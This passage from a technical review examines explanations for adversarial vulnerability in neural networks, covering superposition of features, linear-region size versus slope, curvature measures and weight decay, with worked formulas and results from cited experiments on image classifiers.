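In the toy networks, vulnerability to perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input length more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues calculated these attacks from the weights instead of searching for them with gradients. Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the purpose was to avoid gradient masking by the ReLU units.

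### From feature directions to boundary distance

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) derives the best attack on a simple classifier with a bottleneck. A matrix W_e maps the input x to a vector h = W_e x with m entries, and the score of class c is z_c = w_c·h. Suppose the network predicts class j and the attacker wants it to predict class k.

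1. The two classes tie where z_j = z_k, which means (w_k − w_j)·h = 0. In the space of h, this is a flat decision boundary, and w_k − w_j is its normal, the direction at right angles to it.
2. A perturbation δ moves h by W_e δ. It therefore raises z_k − z_j by (w_k − w_j)·W_e δ, which equals g·δ with g = W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j).
3. Among all perturbations of a given L2 length, the one that points along g raises this difference the most.

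The attack is therefore proportional to W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j), and the distance to the boundary between the two classes is

boundary distance = (z_j − z_k) / ‖W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)‖

This is the earlier formula for a linear classifier, the score divided by the slope, with the slope written in terms of feature directions. The decision boundary is therefore close to the data in the superposition account too, and superposition is a proposed reason why.

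For example, suppose a network stores three inputs in two dimensions, along the directions w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (−0.6, 0.8), and uses the same vectors to read out the classes. The true class is the index of the largest input. For the input (1, 0, 0), h is (1, 0) and the scores are 1, 0 and −0.6, so the network correctly predicts class 1.

An attack towards class 2 uses the difference w₂ − w₁ = (−1, 1). Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 1 and 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the attack runs along (−1, 1, 1.4), which has length 1.99. The score gap is 1, so the attack reaches the boundary after a distance of 1/1.99, or 0.50. The input is then about (0.75, 0.25, 0.35), and classes 1 and 2 tie at a score of 0.54. Any further step in this direction makes the network predict class 2, although the first input is still more than twice as large as either of the others.

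With three dimensions and three orthogonal directions, the attack runs along (−1, 1, 0) and must have length 0.71. It ends at (0.5, 0.5, 0), where the first two inputs are equal, so the network's answer changes only when the true class does.

In the space of h, the starting point is 0.71 from the boundary in both networks. The networks differ because the overlap lets the third input push h towards class 2, even though that input is not evidence for class 2.

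The formula also shows roughly how strong the effect can be. If M directions of length 1 are spread evenly over m dimensions, W_e W_eᵀ is M/m times the identity matrix, so g is √(M/m) times as long as w_k − w_j. For two classes whose own directions are at right angles, storing ten features per dimension would reduce the distance from 0.71 to 0.22.

The factor is much smaller for the last layer of a real classifier. ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 dimensions, which Stevinson and colleagues give as an example of how common superposition is. If the toy formula applied, this overlap would shorten the distance by a factor of only √(1000/512), or about 1.4. On CIFAR-10, the same network has far more dimensions than classes, so its class directions don't need to overlap at all. Yet Crawford and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made the perturbations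 that change features about four times as long. Overlap could explain a difference that large only if it occurred in earlier layers, where nobody knows the list of features. Gorton and Lewis argue that the effect builds up in those layers because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next.

The bottleneck network has only one linear region, like the linear classifier that Szegedy and colleagues attacked, so an attack never makes the network switch to another circuit, as Humayun and colleagues use the term.

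### Tests where the features are known

Stevinson and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task. Each class has its own block of input numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero, and the true class is the one whose block has the largest sum. This let them recompute the true class after an attack and count the attack as successful only if it changed the prediction but not the true class.

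PGD perturbations closely matched the theoretical direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity between the perturbations and the theoretical direction was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, it was about zero. Adding ReLU units to the readout hardly changed the results. Perturbations from the gradient-free Square Attack had a similarity of 0.55 in the largest network.

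The agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it appears. In a linear network, the gradient that PGD follows is a weighted sum of the vectors W_eᵀ(w_c − w_j) over the rival classes c. When one rival dominates the sum, PGD must move in almost exactly the predicted direction, even if the class directions are orthogonal. Shi and colleagues also caution that the attack formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

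The more informative tests changed the amount of overlap. When Stevinson and colleagues removed the bottleneck by giving the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any limit they tried. If the directions are orthogonal and equally long, each score is proportional to the true sum for its class, so no attack can succeed. The experiment showed that training reaches this solution when the network has enough dimensions.

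They also kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes. The table gives robust accuracy at a limit of 0.2.

| Bottleneck | One class per dimension | Two per dimension | Three per dimension | Four per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes can explain only a small part of the fall, though more classes might make the task harder even without overlap. Ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, while eight classes in two dimensions kept 11.1%. The distance formula accounts well for the 11.1%. Eight evenly spaced directions in a plane are 45° apart, so with one input number per class, an input with a single entry of 1 lies 0.19 from the nearest boundary, just inside the attack limit. With four directions, the distance is 0.5.

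A further test kept one class direction orthogonal to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts, because the dot product of its direction with w_k − w_j is zero.

The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. Stevinson and colleagues compare two networks that store classes 1 and 2 along (1, 0) and (0, 1). One stores class 3 along (1, 1)/√2 and the other along (1, −1)/√2. In the first network, an attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the third input unchanged. In the second, the attack changes the third input more than either of the others, and the distance from (1, 0, 0) to the boundary between those two classes falls from 0.71 to 0.50. Both networks store three features in two dimensions, so counting features per dimension would not distinguish them.

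This also suggests how superposition might fit with the split between features and bugs. In the worked example, the attack along (−1, 1, 1.4) raises the second input, which is some real evidence for class 2. A new network could learn something useful from that part, as in the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. The attack also raises the third input, which helps only because of how this network arranges its directions. That part would be a bug in Nakkiran's sense unless other networks arrange their directions similarly, as some do. Attacks transferred between toy networks in 5% to 98% of cases, depending on how similar their arrangements were.

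### Vision transformers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on real images and inserted a bottleneck just before the final scores. They tested whether an attack changes the scores of uninvolved classes as the overlaps predict. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score.

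For each successful attack from class s to class t, they compared two lists. The first contains the predicted effect on each class c, w_c·(w_t − w_s). The second contains the estimated actual effect, which is the perturbation multiplied by the gradient of each class score with respect to the pixels. They left out s and t because the attack's goal determines the signs of the effects on them. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, with attacks limited to 2/255 in L-infinity.

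| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation of the two lists | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation also fell as the bottleneck widened on three other image datasets and in two other architectures. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

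Part of the correlation arises because the bottleneck has only two dimensions. Every perturbation moves h within a plane, and a successful one has to move it towards the target's side of the boundary. If successful attacks moved h in random directions on that side, the average correlation would still be about 0.64, assuming that the class directions are evenly spread. The measured 0.89 is well above this baseline, which shows that attacks move h fairly directly towards the boundary. In a wider bottleneck, h can move sideways in more directions, so the correlation should fall regardless of what makes the network fragile.

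Class directions can also overlap for reasons other than a lack of space. Stevinson and colleagues found that the direction for "cat" was closer to the one for "dog" than to those for less similar classes. An attack that adds a cat-like pattern to an image might raise both the "cat" and "dog" scores because the two animals share visual features.

The results in the last column of the table are the most serious problem for the account. Widening the bottleneck from two to ten dimensions removed four-fifths of the overlap and most of the predicted attack structure, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. The network with the least overlap also kept a smaller share of its correct answers under attack, about 15%, compared with 20% for the network with the most overlap.

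Stevinson and colleagues use the same figures to argue against the explanation that a tight bottleneck makes networks fragile by reducing their general capacity. As the bottleneck widened, accuracy on images degraded by noise, blur and weather effects rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, closely following clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack barely moved. This separates adversarial fragility from a general loss of capacity, but it also shows that overlap between class directions did not keep the wide networks fragile. The cause may have been overlap between features in earlier layers or the fragile patterns in the data.

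Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but say they have not shown it to be necessary. They suggest that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, so superposition may be the main weakness where capacity is tight and secondary elsewhere. The results for wide bottlenecks are consistent with this.

### Does robustness reduce superposition?

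Gorton and Lewis looked for a causal link in both directions. They used the toy design from 2022, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and controlled superposition through the data. When every input contains every feature, interference is constant and the network gains little by storing more features than it has dimensions. It stores more when features are rare. Across 30 networks, they varied the share of features present in an input from 100% to 10%. As features became rarer, both the number of features per dimension and vulnerability to attack rose. The correlation between these two measures was about 0.99 for attacks calculated from the weights.

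Changing the rarity of features also changes the attacked inputs, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Gorton and Lewis expect the change in inputs to work against their result, because inputs with fewer active features switch on fewer ReLU units and give an attack fewer routes through the network.

The one clear exception to the trend was a dip in vulnerability when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, like the two features on a single line at the start of this section. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements are less vulnerable than others with the same number of features per dimension.

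Training the toy networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs reduced both their vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high without adversarial training. But adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so the training must have changed something that the number of features per dimension does not capture.

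Gorton and Lewis measured superposition in real networks indirectly, because nobody has a complete list of the features in an ordinary image classifier. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary. They reasoned that a layer with more superposition should be harder to rebuild from a fixed number of directions. Among ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the adversarially trained ones had consistently lower reconstruction error.

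Gorton and Lewis say they could think of no other explanation for the lower error, but at least one other is plausible. If adversarial training makes a network ignore many fine patterns in the image, its activations may vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier for a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap. Shi and colleagues also regard the untested confounds as a limit on this evidence. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their measure is a proxy and that there is no method for setting the amount of superposition in a real network. Their experiment on real networks can therefore show that robust training changes the proxy, but not that reducing superposition would make a network robust.

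A different proxy gives a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also train sparse autoencoders but count "effective features". If p_i is the share of total activation that belongs to dictionary direction i, the count is

F = exp( −Σ p_i log p_i )

The formula gives exactly F when F directions share the activation equally, and a number close to 1 when one direction dominates. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, which correlated at 0.94 with the known values in toy networks.

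If superposition causes fragility, adversarial training should reduce the number of effective features everywhere. In small networks trained on handwritten digits or clothing images, it reduced the number by up to 60% with ten classes but increased it up to twofold with two. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest layers. That rise disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

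Bereska and colleagues conclude that the direction of the effect depends on how hard the task is relative to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, but one without it has to drop some features. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, since ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is a much harder task for a ResNet-18 than CIFAR-10.

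The results contradict a simple rule that robust networks have less superposition, but they are less decisive about interference, because F depends on how activation is shared among features, not on the angles between them. A network could store more features and still become more robust if the features an attacker can easily change do not overlap with those that decide the class. Bereska and colleagues also caution that the count depends on the quality of the autoencoder and suits comparisons better than absolute claims.

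### Following an attack through a circuit

In the strongest version of the account, which is about circuits, a perturbation weakly activates many features, these falsely activate others that they overlap with, and the false activations cause the network to compute the wrong class. To test this fully, a researcher would have to identify the features in an ordinary trained network, follow the false activation from layer to layer, and show that blocking it restores the correct answer. The work of 2025 and 2026 has tested only parts of this chain.

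Gorton and Lewis counted the dictionary features active in ResNet-18. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 for images attacked with PGD, as one would expect if attacks worked by activating many features at once. But a one-step attack raised it only to 128. One-step attacks also fool ordinary networks, though less reliably, so a wrong answer does not seem to require many extra features. The count also doesn't show which of the extra features overlap, or whether any of them caused the error.

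Stevinson and colleagues ran a preliminary study on the image half of a CLIP model, using 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked images and a dictionary of 49,152 features. They first checked whether a sparse autoencoder preserves an attack or filters it out. When they replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, accuracy on the attacked images rose from zero to only 1% or 2% in three of the layers, and to 11% in the last. The dictionary therefore captures most of what makes the attacks work, so it is a reasonable tool for tracing them. They then compared which features were active and how strongly, but did not trace how one feature activates another. They leave extending the study to intermediate layers for future work.

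Other studies examine circuits without testing interference. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) identifies the connections a vision transformer uses to recognise a particular class and steers the model's behaviour through them. Its keywords include typographic attacks, which place a misleading word in the picture, but these are visible changes rather than small perturbations. According to *EXP-CAM* (2025), Rajaram and colleagues extracted circuits from vision models in 2024 and showed that targeted edits could change predictions and improve robustness. Such edits might help by removing a fragile pattern, so their success would not show that overlapping features caused the problem.

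The closest result for language models that Shi and colleagues review involves a single feature. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of 129 two-choice questions correctly. Adding harmful intent to the questions reduced its accuracy to 48.1%, and suppressing one feature linked to refusal raised it to 93%. Reversing most of the effect of a changed input by intervening on one feature is the kind of evidence needed to support the circuit account. But the added text changed the meaning of the questions, so this was not an adversarial example, and the experiment did not measure overlap between features.

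The tools for tracing circuits are also still weak. Shi and colleagues report a test in which a language model had to pick which of three to five similar features would steer a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.457 using examples of what activates each feature, and 0.381 when it was also given the downstream connections. Superposition may be part of the difficulty, since the weights between overlapping features appear to mix real connections with interference.

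Shi and colleagues note that nobody has yet reduced the overlap in a network without changing its capacity, then tested whether it becomes more robust while still performing its task well. This experiment would be more direct than the toy experiments, which removed overlap by adding dimensions and therefore also changed capacity.

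## Region size against slope

A ReLU network's score can change sharply near an image either because the slope is already steep there or because the surrounding linear regions are so small that a short step reaches a steeper one. The account based on region boundaries emphasises region size, but for a linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary depends only on the score and the slope.

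### A single region can be fragile

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples. When a perturbation η is added to the input of a linear classifier with weights w, the score changes by w·η. If no input value may change by more than ε, the most effective attack moves every value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The effect is

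shift in score = ε · ‖w‖₁ = ε · m · n

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, m their average and n the number of inputs. The shift grows in proportion to n, although no single value changes by more than ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, to tell the digit 3 from 7. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under this attack with ε = 0.25. They concluded that neural networks are fragile because they are too linear. Designers choose units such as ReLU partly because their nearly linear behaviour makes networks easier to train.

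The growth with n matters only if the clean score grows more slowly, but in Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits the clean score grew as fast. Even so, large linear regions do not guarantee robustness, because the logistic regression has a single region covering the whole input space and is not robust.

Random networks also show that slope and region size can vary separately. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) studied the largest change in output per unit of L-infinity perturbation in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*. In wide networks with random weights and no added constants, this maximum is proportional to n · √(1 + ln L), where L is the number of hidden layers. A network with 100 hidden layers is therefore only about 2.4 times as steep as one with a single hidden layer, apart from a constant factor. With common choices of random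 added constants, the upper bound grows roughly with the square root of the depth.

As a network gains neurons, region boundaries become denser much faster than the slope changes. Hanin and Rolnick, in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, found that the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary at initialisation is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. If the width stays the same, making the network 100 times deeper makes this distance about 100 times smaller.

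### One set of regions, many decision boundaries

A network's last layer computes the class scores as weighted sums of the outputs of the last hidden units. Changing the last layer's weights moves the decision boundary but not the region boundaries, which lie where hidden units switch.

For example, take two hidden units, ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2), with a positive example at (2, 1) and a negative one at (1, 1). Compare two last layers:

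f = ReLU(x1) + 0.1 · ReLU(x2) − 1.6

g = ReLU(x1) − 10 · ReLU(x2) + 8.5

The networks f and g both give the positive example a score of 0.5 and the negative one a score of −0.5. In both networks, the region boundaries are the two axes, and each example is 1 unit from the nearest axis. But f has a slope of length 1.005, so its decision boundary is 0.50 from each example, while g has a slope of length 10.05, so its decision boundary is only 0.05 away.

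Networks with the same regions can therefore differ greatly in robustness. But training adjusts all layers at once, so region density and boundary distance could still change together in practice, as the claim about region migration requires.

### Neighbouring regions that hardly differ

Counting regions gives every boundary equal weight, although the slope may change much more at some boundaries than at others. If a slope starts at 1 and increases by 0.001 at each of a hundred boundaries, it reaches only 1.1, but it can change from 1 to −1 at a single boundary.

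Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, studied the shape of linear regions and how neighbouring regions relate, rather than only counting them. They found that the gradient changes little from one region to the next in small trained networks. They also found that different optimisation techniques produce completely different regions in networks with similar accuracy.

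In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) tested region counts against a direct measure of nonlinearity. They shifted each of 1,024 training images in eight ways and joined the shifted copies with straight segments to form a closed path. Along each segment, they counted the regions and computed the absolute deviation, which is the total gap between the network's scores and a straight line between the scores at the segment's two ends.

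The two measures were almost unrelated, with rank correlations across paths ranging from −0.15 to 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Giving 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels increased the deviation on nearly every path in both architectures tested. The wrong labels also increased the number of regions on 95% of paths in a ResNet-18, but on none in VGG8, a smaller convolutional network.

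The number of regions and the deviation also responded differently to width. As Gamba and colleagues widened a ResNet-18 trained on partly mislabelled data, the number of regions kept rising, but the deviation peaked at the width where the network could first fit every label, then fell along with the test error. Large networks can therefore have more regions that differ less from one another.

Absolute deviation also has a weakness, because multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than one increases it without changing any decision. Gamba and colleagues also compared it with test error rather than robustness. Still, their results show that counting regions is a poor substitute for measuring how the function bends.

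### How far the slope at an image remains accurate

Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured this directly for image encoders. An encoder is the part of a network that turns an image into a vector called an embedding, from which a classifier's last layer computes its scores. The encoder's slope at an image is a matrix J, which predicts that a step of length η in direction u will move the embedding by ηJu.

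1. Choose an image x and 2,048 random directions u, and record how far the embedding Φ actually moves for a range of step lengths η.
2. Compute the size ratio, which is the average of ‖Φ(x + ηu) − Φ(x)‖²/η² divided by the average of ‖Ju‖².
3. Compute the average cosine of the angle between the actual and the predicted movement.
4. Find the smallest η at which the size ratio leaves the range from 0.9 to 1.11 or the cosine falls below 0.9. This is the departure scale, where the linear regime ends.

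In a ReLU encoder, J predicts the change in output exactly until a step crosses a region boundary, so the departure scale is at least the distance to the nearest boundary. It can be much longer if neighbouring regions are similar. The departure scale is therefore a good measure of a region's effective size, and it also works for networks with smooth units such as GELU.

Szymkowiak and colleagues measure the scale at which the linear regime ends in gray levels, the root-mean-square change per pixel value on the 0–255 scale. For seven encoders without adversarial training, the median over 1,000 ImageNet images ranged from 0.05 gray levels for CLIP to 0.31 for DINOv2, a self-supervised network. A ResNet-50 had a median of 0.15. In most of these networks, the median is smaller than the error of about 0.29 gray levels caused by rounding pixel values to whole numbers, as ordinary image files do.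 An L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows each pixel value to change by up to eight gray levels.

Such short regimes are consistent with Zhang and Wu. Each boundary may change the slope only slightly, but a step smaller than one gray level can cross many boundaries, and the changes add up. In three supervised encoders, the embedding's direction of movement had largely turned away from its starting direction after about 0.3 gray levels.

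In CIFAR-10 ResNets with 8 to 218 layers, the departure scale was inversely proportional to depth at initialisation, roughly as expected from Hanin and Rolnick's result. After training, it was nearly the same at every depth, so it does not simply follow the number of units.

Memorisation did not shorten the departure scale either. A ResNet-18 trained on randomly shuffled CIFAR-10 labels had a scale 2.5 times as long as one trained on the true labels, and 3.2 times as long with GELU units. When Szymkowiak and colleagues fine-tuned three ImageNet encoders on 1,000 images with shuffled labels, the scale around those images stayed the same in one encoder, doubled in another and grew fivefold in the third. Humayun and colleagues had found that random labels prolong the crowding of region boundaries, but that crowding evidently need not make the function less linear around an image.

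### Adversarial training and the linear regime

If robustness came from large effective regions, adversarial training should lengthen the linear regime. The table gives median departure scales along random directions, in gray levels. The last column uses a tolerance of 50% instead of 10%.

| Network | Limit in adversarial training | Scale at 10% | Scale at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 0.23 | 1.03 |
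| ResNet-50 | L2, from 0.03 to 5 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.63–0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 1/255 | 0.46 | 1.43 |
| ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 2/255 | 0.43 | 1.39 |
| ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 4/255 | 0.38 | 1.29 |
| ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| ConvNeXt-T | none | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| ConvNeXt-T | L-infinity, 4/255 | 0.42 | 1.29 |
| ViT-S/16 | none | 0.23 | 1.06 |
| ViT-S/16 | L-infinity, 4/255 | 0.77 | 2.39 |

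Training against L2 attacks left the length of the linear regime almost unchanged, though it became shorter at the looser tolerance. Training against L-infinity attacks up to 4/255 made the regime about two to three times as long, but the ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 had the shortest one in the table. At the 10% tolerance, every linear regime ended before a change of one gray level, although the training limits allowed changes of one to eight gray levels.

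The slope changed far more than the region size. As the training limit rose across the L2 networks, the mean squared length of Ju fell by a factor of about 1,700, or about 41 in length. Szymkowiak and colleagues conclude that adversarial training shrinks the linear prediction without extending the range over which it holds, though their L-infinity results are a partial exception.

The distance to the decision boundary depends on the slope of the class scores relative to the gap between them, and a measurement of the embedding includes neither. Shrinking all of a network's embeddings 41-fold and enlarging its last-layer weights by the same factor would leave every decision unchanged, so the factor of 41 isn't a gain in boundary distance.

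The slope at the image also understates how much the robust networks respond to larger perturbations. The highest median size ratio rose from 2.6 without adversarial training to 658 at the largest L2 limit. Multiplying these ratios by the squared slopes gives a rough comparison of the responses. At its peak, the robust network's embedding moved about 40% as far per unit of perturbation as the ordinary network's did, whereas the slopes alone would suggest one forty-first as far. The robust network's peak came at 37 gray levels, more than ten times its training limit of about 3.3. Adversarial training therefore seems to have flattened the function mainly within that limit.

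### What happens on the way to the decision boundary

Attackers do not choose random directions, so Szymkowiak and colleagues also measured the linear regime along the steps of DeepFool. In a truly linear network, DeepFool's first step would always change the label.

In four ordinary ImageNet classifiers, the first step changed the label for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images. The step's median length was 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels, while the median departure scale in the same direction was at most 0.04. The step went beyond the linear regime for 77% to 90% of images. In those cases, it changed the label 0.2% to 6.0% of the time in three networks and 25.5% of the time in the fourth. When the step stayed within the regime, it changed the label 57% to 90% of the time.

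The slope remained useful beyond the regime. DeepFool's first step typically changed the score gap by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount, and the method usually needed at most four steps, even when the first step was over ten times the departure scale.

These results are evidence against the idea that small regions make ordinary networks fragile. The score changed less than the slope predicted, so bending usually put the decision boundary somewhat further away than it would have been in a single linear region with the same slope. The boundary was still close because the slope was steep relative to the score gap.

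### Why other studies find that robust networks are more linear

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They found that fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on adversarial examples sharply reduced the curvature of its loss, meaning how quickly the loss gradient changes as the input moves. They measured curvature by comparing gradients a finite step apart, because the scores of a ReLU network have no curvature inside a linear region.

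Their theorem relates curvature to robustness. Suppose the loss must rise by c before the class changes, its gradient has length g, and its largest curvature is ν. If the loss is approximately quadratic, the smallest successful perturbation has a length of at least

(g/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1 )

and exactly this length if the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature. With c = 1 and g = 1, the length approaches 1 as the curvature goes to zero and is 0.5 at a curvature of 4. Doubling the gradient with no curvature would also halve it. In their networks, the average cosine between the gradient and the direction of largest curvature was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, so the bound is fairly tight for the robust network.

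One-step attacks gave further evidence. At an L-infinity limit of 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under a one-step attack but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. The fine-tuned network kept 61.0% under the one-step attack and 56.9% under PGD. A one-step attack uses only the gradient at the original image, so it can nearly match PGD only if that gradient remains useful across most of the allowed range.

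The explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, which attributes adversarial examples to linearity, is incomplete because a linear function is fragile only when its slope is steep.

In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022), Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues pointed out that a smaller gradient makes this kind of curvature smaller, so they divided the curvature of the loss at each input by the length of the loss gradient there. The table shows averages for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100.

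| Training | Gradient length | Curvature | Normalised curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 501 | 64 |
| Penalty on curvature | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 8.9 | 777 | 89 |
| Both penalties | 9.9 | 154 | 25 |

Adversarial training reduced even the normalised curvature about fourfold. The curvature penalty reduced it nearly as much without shortening the gradient, but the resulting network was barely more robust than the ordinary one. Penalising the gradient instead improved robustness considerably.

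Srinivas and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the loss can change, and this limit grows with both the gradient and the normalised curvature. Keeping both small is therefore sufficient for robustness. The theorem doesn't establish that either is necessary, although they describe low curvature as necessary.

Normalised curvature also depends on the size of the scores. For a logistic regression, it equals the length of w times the probability of the true class. Halving w and the added constant roughly halves the normalised curvature at a confidently classified image, although every decision stays the same, the model still has one linear region, and the departure scale of the score is still infinite. Part of the measured fall in curvature could therefore come from smaller scores and slopes rather than from a function that bends less. Srinivas and colleagues make a related point when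 they explain why the gradient penalty also lowered curvature.

*Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2023) measures linearity in a fourth way, by tracking how a video's embedding moves from frame to frame and averaging the angles between successive steps. The embedding's path was straighter than the video's path in pixel space for most adversarially trained image classifiers, but more curved for ordinary ones. Among CIFAR-10 networks, those with straighter paths tended to be more accurate under one of AutoAttack's PGD attacks.

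The link did not hold for every robust network. Adversarially trained networks that label every pixel of an image still made the paths more curved. VOneNet did too, although its fixed early layers, modelled on the visual cortex, make it more resistant to attacks than a standard network. Angles between frames are also weak evidence about the linear regime, because they compare large steps with one another and not with the slope at an image.

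The studies therefore measured different things:

| Study | Function | Direction | Nonlinearity measured as | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | loss | all, including the most curved | absolute change in gradient | large fall |
| Srinivas and colleagues | loss | most curved | change relative to gradient length | about fourfold fall |
| Szymkowiak and colleagues | embedding | random | error relative to predicted movement | little change (L2), usually a fall (L-infinity) |
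| Harrington and colleagues | embedding | between video frames | angle between steps | fall in most classifiers |

Much of the conflict comes from the difference between absolute and relative error. If a network's slope becomes 41 times gentler and its relative error at a given distance stays the same, its absolute error also becomes 41 times smaller. The network becomes much flatter without its linear regime getting longer. A single-step attack can also succeed beyond that regime, because it needs most of the gradient's signs to stay correct, not a prediction accurate to within 10%.

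The measurements by Srinivas and colleagues are even consistent with a short regime. At a normalised curvature of 64, the gradient can change by its own length over an L2 distance of about 0.016, if the curvature stays constant. That distance is four times the ordinary network's, but well below the limit of 0.1 used in adversarial training. A fairer comparison would measure the class scores of ordinary and robust networks along the directions of successful attacks, and divide the error by the score gap.

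### The version of the region account that survives

The claim that a network is robust because its linear regions are large does not hold up. But region boundaries do determine where the slope can change, and a perturbation's effect is the sum of its effects in the regions it crosses:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = Σ A_k · δ_k

Here δ_k is the part of the perturbation in region k, and A_k is the slope there. Suppose f(x) is the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's. If no slope within a distance ε of x is longer than f(x)/ε, the gap cannot fall below zero within that distance. With a gap of 1 and a limit of 0.5, any slope up to 2 is safe. The condition does not depend on the number of regions, so a network with ten thousand gently sloping regions around an image is as safe as one with a single region of the same steepness.

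The condition also detects the false robustness in the earlier one-dimensional example of region migration. The slope there was zero at both data points but 10 around the decision boundary, far above the 1/1.2 that the condition allows for an attack limit of 1.2.

Region migration could make a network robust if it left only gentle slopes everywhere within the attack limit. To test this, researchers would have to bound or search for the steepest slopes across that whole range, instead of counting region boundaries within a radius hundreds of times smaller. Even a positive result would not show why ordinary training produces steep slopes near the data, which the accounts based on fragile patterns and superposition try to explain.

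## Weight decay and low-rank representations

Weight decay is a routine part of training that pulls a network's weights towards zero. In its common form, which *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) describes, training minimises

loss + (λ/2) · ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the L2 length of all the weights together and λ is the strength of the decay. Two of the accounts seem to disagree about its effect on robustness. Patel and Montúfar argue that stronger decay thins out the region boundaries near the data, which they connect with robustness. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it squeezes a network's features into fewer dimensions, where they interfere and give an attacker more to exploit. Neither paper reports robust accuracy at different strengths of decay, even in its appendices.

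### Low rank, small weights and few region boundaries

For each layer l, Patel and Montúfar consider the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the units' weighted inputs change with each pixel. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which the layer can respond to a small change in the image. The average rank over the data is the layer's local rank, LR_l. In its simplest form, Theorem 5 gives

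LC ≤ K · C · Σ √LR_l, summed over the layers

where C limits how much any layer can amplify a change in the pixels, and K collects constants that depend on the noise and the size of the network. Local complexity, LC, is high only if many units have long gradients. A Jacobian with few independent directions, each amplified by at most C, leaves little room for that. If the local rank fell from 100 to 25 in every layer and C stayed the same, the bound would halve.

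Conversely, the second half of the theorem shows that low local complexity limits the number of directions to which a layer responds more strongly than a chosen threshold. In networks trained to map one set of random numbers to another, local complexity and local rank fell together late in training, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.99 depending on the layer. On MNIST, local rank changed in a more complicated way, but it dropped around when local complexity fell and accuracy under attack rose.

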